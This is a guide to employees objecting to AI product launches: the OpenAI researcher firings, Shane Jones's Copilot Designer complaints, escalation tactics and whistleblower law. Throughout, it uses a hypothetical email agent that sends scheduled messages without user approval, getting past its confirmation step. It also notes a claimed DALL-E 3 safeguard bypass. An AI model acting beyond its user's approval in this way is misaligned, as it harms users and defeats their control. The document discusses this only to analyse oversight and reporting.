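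OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's newest models becoming harder to monitor, and denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

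Each of them gives a different account of what happened:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies while the investigation went on, and he believed he was following them.
- Balesni was working across companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI models. The letter says that OpenAI directors and executives supported this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".
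- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies punishing the three researchers for their views. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and wrote that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports these replies and notes that OpenAI did not answer directly when asked which policies the researchers had allegedly broken. On 9 October the company said publicly that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that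 its work required a high degree of trust.

OpenAI's statements about METR are hard to reconcile. Forlini reported that the company did not link the firings to the researchers' communication with METR. But the spokesperson's wording implies that sharing information with an evaluator was at least part of the case, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator. That fits Korbak's account of the reason he heard, but it may not fit his claim that he had followed the rules, since an employee with permission to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the permission doesn't cover.

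The three had also recently criticised AI companies in public. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that it let him say so. OpenAI fired them about three weeks later. It may have tolerated the opinions and acted only on the information, or it may have looked harder at the information because of the opinions. As in Beiermeister's case, the timing isn't enough to tell which.

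None of the three is known to have objected to another team's launch, so their case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats such objections. It is more relevant to people who discuss a launch with outside evaluators. They should get written confirmation of what they may share, with whom, and who approves exceptions, especially while the company is still writing its rules.

Later events partly favoured the researchers. On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). They also asked him to keep the pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight existed. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end or restrict METR's work, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR among four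 organisations whose staff would assess its safety work from inside the company.

Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive, and many safety researchers think it falls far short of that promise. But the pilot has rules for employees' discussions with assessors, which staff can now consult before they talk to METR.

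### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones was a more typical objector. He was an engineering manager at Microsoft who did not work on Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, but tested it in his own time. In late 2023 he found that it would produce violent and sexualised images, as well as images of teenagers with assault rifles. He reported this inside Microsoft and urged the company to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards.

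He told CNBC that Microsoft acknowledged his reports but would not withdraw the product, and referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model generated the images. When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to take the model down. He deleted the post after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to US senators. In March, while still a Microsoft employee, he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

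Microsoft replied that it had internal channels for investigating and fixing such problems, and that it encouraged employees to use them so it could validate and test their concerns. It also said it had arranged meetings for Jones with product leaders and its Office of Responsible AI. This is a weak answer to Jones, because he had already used internal channels for about three months and was complaining about the results.

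Microsoft had a better answer to Jones's claim in January that he knew a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards. Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated and found that the technique did not bypass their safety systems. If they were right, Jones had made an error in public that a product engineer might have caught in private. His other evidence was stronger, since anyone with the product could check it by typing a prompt and looking at the picture. CNBC did so and got similar images. Within days of CNBC's report in March, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts described in it.

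The block came after months of internal reports and two days of press coverage, which suggests that publicity helped, but the block covered only particular prompts and the product stayed on sale. Jones could also demonstrate the fault without disclosing a confidential test, because the product was already public. Few people who object before a launch can do that. Someone who wanted to show publicly that the email agent sent scheduled messages without approval would have to reveal the test log of 12 June.

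### When to bypass colleagues anyway

An objector sometimes has good reason not to warn the team that owns the launch, and that reason determines whom to leave out. If the team's lead is hiding the problem, the objector has no reason to bypass launch review, Compliance or the shared manager. Bypassing them would be justified only if they were hiding it too, and even then the objector would normally go to the board before anyone outside the organization.

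Conflicts of interest are more common than concealment and harder to judge. Nearly everyone senior at an AI developer gains something from a successful launch, so that alone can't disqualify a reviewer. The objector has a stronger case if the reviewer made the disputed decision, has a say in the objector's next promotion, or would personally have to explain the delay. The usual remedy is to ask for a different reviewer and say why.

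Imminent serious harm can justify skipping a conversation with the lead, because talking takes time. At the May failure rate, an email agent with 500 users would send about three unauthorised messages an hour, so an objector could reasonably give the lead an hour to answer. With 50,000 users, it would send more than 300 an hour, too many to justify waiting for a reply.

An ignored deadline is the easiest justification to prove, but it justifies going only to the next person, not to a newspaper, because one person's silence does not show whether the next person would have listened.

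In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies proposed a rule for when staff could take concerns to the public. In an open letter, which thezvi reprinted, they accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Until such a process existed, they wanted staff to remain free to report concerns publicly. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

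OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous integrity hotline and a board safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline that reaches only the company would not meet the letter's requests, which included a route to regulators and outside experts.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the letter went too far. He argued that confidential information from a frontier developer can be dangerous, and that the proposal would let safety staff disclose it on their own judgement. He wrote that company leaders had long let employees warn about AI in public, as long as they didn't cross "just one red line" by sharing confidential information. If many employees crossed it, leaders might stop telling safety staff anything sensitive.

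Achiam's argument is persuasive for most launches, because disclosing something like a recipe for making an agent send private mail could hurt the users the objector wants to protect. The argument is weaker when the confidential fact is that the company has hidden a severe danger, since a rule against disclosure would protect the concealment. The single red line he describes also depends on companies drawing it clearly and in advance, and Korbak and Aschenbrenner both say they believed they were on the permitted side of it.

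### Announcing the escalation

In most disputes an objector can reach the same senior person without going around anyone. They tell the team that they are escalating, show it the text, and invite it to write a joint statement of the disagreement. Suppose the decision-maker has refused to turn off scheduled sending in the email agent, and the objector wants the vice president over both teams to look at the decision. On the morning of 15 June they write to the product lead:

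> I still disagree about scheduled sending, so at 4 p.m. today I'll ask the vice president to review the decision. I've attached my draft. Please correct anything I have wrong and add your view in your own words. I'd prefer to send one statement from both of us, and I'm free all morning to work on it. If we can't agree on one, I'll send my draft at 4 and copy you.

The message lets the lead correct the text but not stop it. Without the fixed time, a lead who wants to delay could keep asking for one more meeting until the launch date arrives. The objector should make the lead's factual corrections, but any objection to the conclusion belongs in the lead's part of the statement.

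NASA's formal dissents use a joint document of this kind, and a product dispute needs only a short one:

> We agree that the confirmation step blocked eight of nine routes on 12 June, that a scheduled message went out without the user's approval, and that the fix is due on 2 July. The objector thinks we should launch on 18 June with scheduled sending off, because we don't know how many people will use it and users can't recall a message sent to the wrong person. The product lead thinks we should launch with it on, because she or he expects few people to schedule mail before 2 July and the feature is a main reason customers want the agent. We need a decision by noon on 16 June on whether scheduled sending will be on or off at launch.

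The vice president can read this in a minute and doesn't have to work out which version of the facts to believe. Writing it may also narrow the dispute. If the lead expects few people to schedule mail in the first two weeks, the objector can ask why customers would miss the feature during that time. The lead may answer that several large customers have asked for it by name, which the objector didn't know.

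A joint statement can go wrong if one side is much better at writing or negotiating. The stronger side may turn "a message went out without approval" into "one edge case remains". Each side should write its own view, and the agreed facts should include the test result in plain words. If they can't agree on the facts by the end of the morning, separate statements are better than a vague joint one.

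### Does a warning invite pressure or retaliation?

The main argument against announcing an escalation is that it gives the team time to resist. The lead could call the objector's manager, give the vice president a favourable account first, or restrict access to the test log. A lead with influence over the objector's career could also use that influence against them.

Giving the lead four or five hours' notice before escalating allows time to correct a page but little time to organise a campaign. If the objector fears that evidence will disappear, they can ask launch review to preserve the test log before writing to the lead. They can also send the escalation to the vice president and the lead at the same time, which leaves no time for pressure, but the vice president may then read an error that the lead would have caught.

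The risk of retaliation depends partly on whether the objector can stay hidden. Suppose the team has a chance *p* of identifying someone who escalates secretly, and a chance *h* of retaliating if it does. If the team can retaliate only against someone it has identified, the risk of retaliation for a secret escalation is *ph*. Announcing the escalation is safer for the objector when the chance of retaliation for doing so, *o*, is less than *ph*.

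The objector in the email dispute has already signed a memo, so *p* might be 95%. If *h* were 20%, announcing would be safer as long as *o* was below 19%, and people usually resent an open challenge less than a hidden one. But if forty people had seen the same test result and the objector had said nothing yet, *p* for an anonymous report might be only 10%. Announcing would then be safer only if *o* were below 2%. Nobody has measured these probabilities at an AI developer. Still, the comparison shows that an objector has a sound argument for staying anonymous if they have a specific reason to fear the lead and nobody has yet connected them with the concern.

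The OpenAI firings suggest that openness does not always protect an employee. By their own accounts, Balesni kept his managers informed and Wang reported her mistake within minutes, but both lost their jobs. An objector's main reason for announcing an escalation should be to get the facts right. Even a hostile lead can help with that, because the lead has a strong motive to find mistakes in the draft before the vice president reads it.

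## What protects an employee who objects internally?

Most US employers can dismiss someone for any reason that no law or contract forbids, so an employee who loses a job for objecting to a launch needs a specific statute or promise to rely on. Which ones apply depends on what the employee reported, whom they told and where they work. Most statutes protect reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who sincerely thinks a lawful launch is too risky may have no protection, even after following the company's procedure. This section is general information, not legal advice.

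### California's rules for AI developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report certain dangers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The law protects only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. A member of the safety function probably qualifies, but an engineer who builds a different product probably doesn't. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide from a legal publisher, refers more loosely to employees of AI developers, which could mislead that engineer. Legislators removed contractors from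 the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, so these rules don't protect them. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

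- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The objector can instead show that the developer has broken the act itself, which is often easier. The act requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to comply with its own published framework for catastrophic risks. If that framework requires a test and a team skips it, the company may have broken California law as well as its own rules, and the objector doesn't have to prove that anyone would have died. The objector should check which document serves as the company's framework under the act. At OpenAI, it is probably the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

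Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The act protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The product lead of a peer team may be none of these, so a private first conversation with the lead may not count as a protected report, though it is still the best way to get a fault fixed. A covered employee can reduce this risk by sending their own manager a short account of the concern on the same day.

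### The anonymous channel and the right to sue

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The developer must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

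According to AIWI, OpenAI's January 2026 policy does not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors. The statute still requires the company to provide them, so a covered employee can cite it when asking for them. AIWI also noted that OpenAI does not limit who may use its anonymous channel for these concerns, and inferred that the company may regard all its employees as covered. Even if it does, a court would apply the statute's definition. The statute does not require a launch to pause during an investigation.

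An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the developer, but only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, according to the National Law Review. Retaliation can be a demotion, a pay cut or an undesirable new role as well as dismissal. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. That rule could decide a dispute over motives like Ryan Beiermeister's, where the timing fits both accounts.

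A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An employee who wins can recover reasonable legal fees. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credited the act with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

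### Older state laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code may still protect an engineer whom SB 53 does not cover. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the section protects public and private employees who report violations of federal, state or local law, either to the government or inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and California splits the burden of proof as it does under SB 53.

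SB 53 expressly preserves the right of other employees to report breaches of the act under section 1102.5. So if an engineer on a neighbouring team tells their manager that a launch has skipped a test required by the company's catastrophic-risk framework, section 1102.5 may protect them even though SB 53's own protections don't.

New York and Illinois protect some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who tells a supervisor about an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois's Whistleblower Act uses a similar standard. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the only exception among states that mostly protect reports of illegality, but the Illinois provision that Bullock and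 Arnold cite makes that state an exception too.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027. Until then, an objector in either state has to rely on the general statutes. Those statutes protect employees who report lawbreaking, so from January they will also cover reports that a developer has violated one of the new acts. An employee may also want to check whether the new acts add any rights of their own.

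### Sarbanes-Oxley and the *Digital Realty* ruling

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. It covers reports to a supervisor or to anyone at the company with authority to investigate. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee does not have to prove that the company intended to retaliate. A company may commit fraud if it tells investors that a safeguard works when it knows otherwise, but an unsafe product is not fraud in itself.

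The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money, including double back pay, but protects fewer people. Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior managers but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

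Somers might have used Sarbanes-Oxley instead, but he did not file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days of losing his job. An employee who spends six months appealing to a company's compliance office could miss the same deadline.

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer in California has sued over his dismissal. The case may eventually test how well these laws protect employees who raise safety concerns. The complaint gives only the engineer's account, so it is not yet evidence that the law protected him.

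### What Congress has proposed

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, is meant to close the gap in protection for employees who report lawful but dangerous projects. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would forbid employers to punish people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, it would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone had broken a law.

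Legisletter's *S. 1792* describes a bill that would protect employees who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and would entitle those who suffer retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would therefore avoid the problem that defeated Somers.

To show why the bill matters, Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would protect that person. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human oversight as a harm, but the employee would also have to expect 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

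The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still in the Senate's health, education and labor committee in June 2026. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had urged the committee's chairman to back it. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same text to the annual defence bill and extending it to contractors. Congress often finishes that bill in December, so an employee should check whether the final version includes the amendment. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress.

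A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, includes a whistleblower section. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Californians could gain federal protection but lose some state protection, depending on the final text.

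### Europe

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers, including contractors, who have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in one of the areas it lists. It covers internal reports as well as reports to authorities. It also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so it can protect someone who reports before a launch. If the employer then harms the reporter, the employer must prove it had another reason. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

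Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Some of the act's duties, including those for high-risk systems, don't apply until December 2027 or later, so there can be no breach of them to report before then. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so details differ.

British law protects workers, such as those at Google DeepMind in London, who tell their employer they reasonably believe someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. The worker must also reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest.

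### How these laws treat the email agent

Suppose the company punishes the objector for the memo of 12 June. Most of the statutes would probably not help.

| Law | Internal reports it protects | The email-agent objection |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act, reported by covered employees | Almost certainly outside |
| California's section 1102.5 | Suspected breaches of any law | Inside only if the objector reasonably suspects a breach |
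| New York's section 740 and Illinois's Whistleblower Act | Suspected breaches, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Probably outside, unless a breach is suspected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Suspected fraud at publicly traded companies | Outside, unless the company has misled investors |
| Dodd-Frank | None, unless the employee has also reported to the SEC | Outside |
| EU whistleblower directive | Suspected breaches of listed areas of EU law, including data protection | Possibly inside, because the messages may contain personal data |

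An agent that sends mail without approval has arguably evaded its user's control, which is one of the behaviors SB 53 lists. But thousands of misdirected messages are very unlikely to injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion in property in one incident. The standard in New York and Illinois is broader, but it concerns health and safety, which most leaks of private mail don't threaten.

One sentence in the memo could also hurt the objector in California. They wrote that they had found no written requirement covering scheduled messages, and so were "asking for a decision about risk, not reporting a breach". A lawyer for the company could quote this to argue that the objector did not suspect a violation, so section 1102.5 doesn't apply.

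The objector had searched for a company rule but had not assessed the law. The objector could more accurately have written, "I have found no launch requirement that covers scheduled messages. I don't know whether privacy or consumer law does, and I've asked the legal team to check." An objector should not allege a crime to gain protection, but has no reason to rule one out.

If the product's help page promised that the agent never sends anything without approval, the 12 June test would contradict that promise. A company that knowingly misleads its customers may break federal and state consumer law, so a California employee who reported the contradiction to launch review, which can have it corrected, would have a much better claim under section 1102.5. The claim could survive even if a court later found no violation, as long as the employee reasonably believed there was one.

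A bill introduced in October would add federal protection for this kind of report. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026) says the bill would cover people who disclose wrongdoing within the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction.

### What a company's promise adds

Many developers promise not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns in good faith. These promises often cover more than the statutes do. OpenAI's policy, for instance, covers safety concerns about launches that don't break any rule. A manager who knows that retaliation can lead to discipline may decide against it, and an employee who suffers it has a procedure to invoke.

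The promise is harder to enforce in court. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim it. Employment contracts at US technology companies commonly include a clause that lets the company end employment at will. Courts in California and some other states sometimes treat a company's policies as an implied contract, but a signed at-will clause usually defeats that argument. The company may also claim attorney-client privilege over its discussions of the report, which would make it harder for the employee to find out why the company acted.

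Even an unenforceable promise can be useful as evidence. If a company's policy requires an investigation before any discipline, but the company fires an objector without one, a court hearing a claim under section 1102.5 may doubt the company's stated reason for the firing. This helps only an employee who has a statutory claim.

Other contracts may matter more than the policy. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. AIWI advises employees to read their confidentiality, severance and equity agreements before reporting, and look for terms that would let the company take money back.

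### How often do internal reporters suffer retaliation?

Nobody has published a reliable rate of retaliation for AI developers, and estimates from other workplaces vary widely. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, the share of employees who said they had suffered retaliation after reporting misconduct rose from about a fifth in 2013 to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Actual retaliation is unlikely to have roughly quadrupled in seven years, so some of the increase probably comes from changes in whom the surveys reached and how they asked.

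The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed federal employees in 2010. About a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals, a similar proportion to that in 1992.

These surveys record what employees believed had happened to them, and mostly concern misconduct such as fraud or waste. The risk may well be lower for an engineer who asks a peer team to turn off a feature, because the engineer isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing, but no survey has measured it.

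AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which more than nine in ten retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. AIWI adds that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. Like the SEC's 95% figure, this one can't establish that, because it doesn't measure what share of internal reporters faced retaliation.

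Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem, 950 inside their company and 50 to a regulator. The companies retaliate against 10% of the internal reporters and 20% of those who went to the regulator, which makes 95 internal cases and 10 external ones. Internal reporters account for 90.5% of the retaliation cases (95 out of 105), even though each was half as likely to face retaliation.

If a share *s* of people who report concerns do so only internally, and the risks of retaliation are *r* for them and *e* for everyone else who reports, then internal reporters make up *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*e*) of retaliation cases. When *s* is close to 1, that fraction will be high for almost any values of *r* and *e*. The legal cases also leave out people who had no statute to sue under, which would include most objectors to a lawful launch.

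### Should an employee report internally at all?

The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where the company's legal department handles reports. It points out that company lawyers must "act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower" (quoted by AIWI). The company also learns from an internal report who knows about the problem, before any regulator does. Under *Digital Realty*, Dodd-Frank does not protect an employee who reports only internally.

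The law elsewhere often favours internal reports. The EU directive requires member states to encourage them where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. Under New York's statute, employees must generally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, there is imminent danger or evidence is likely to be destroyed. SB 53 protects both routes and requires large developers to provide an internal one.

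The Center's advice makes the most sense for suspected fraud or a deliberate cover-up, where a regulator can act and the company has a motive to suppress the report. An employee of a publicly traded company who suspects securities fraud can report to the SEC as well as internally, but Dodd-Frank protects the employee only if they report to the SEC before any retaliation occurs.

The advice suits an ordinary launch dispute much less well. A product lead can turn off scheduled sending in an afternoon, but no US regulator is likely to stop a lawful email agent from launching in three days. An employee who took the test log to an agency with no power over the matter might breach a confidentiality agreement and gain no protection. The internal route is better for objections like this one, even though the law gives employees who use it little protection.

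### When to consult a lawyer

An employee who asks for a test or a confirmation step usually doesn't need a lawyer. Independent legal advice is worth seeking if the employee suspects concealment, is accusing an executive, plans to copy documents or can't tell whether SB 53 covers their job. It is also worth seeking before reporting to a regulator or signing a severance agreement.

An employee who has been demoted, dismissed or given a sudden bad review after objecting should get legal advice within days, because the time limit for a claim may already be running. The lawyer will need the dates of the objection and the punishment, the names of people who knew about the objection, and the employment and equity agreements. The employee should ask the lawyer before handing over confidential product documents. AIWI can put people at AI companies in touch with lawyers who work for free.
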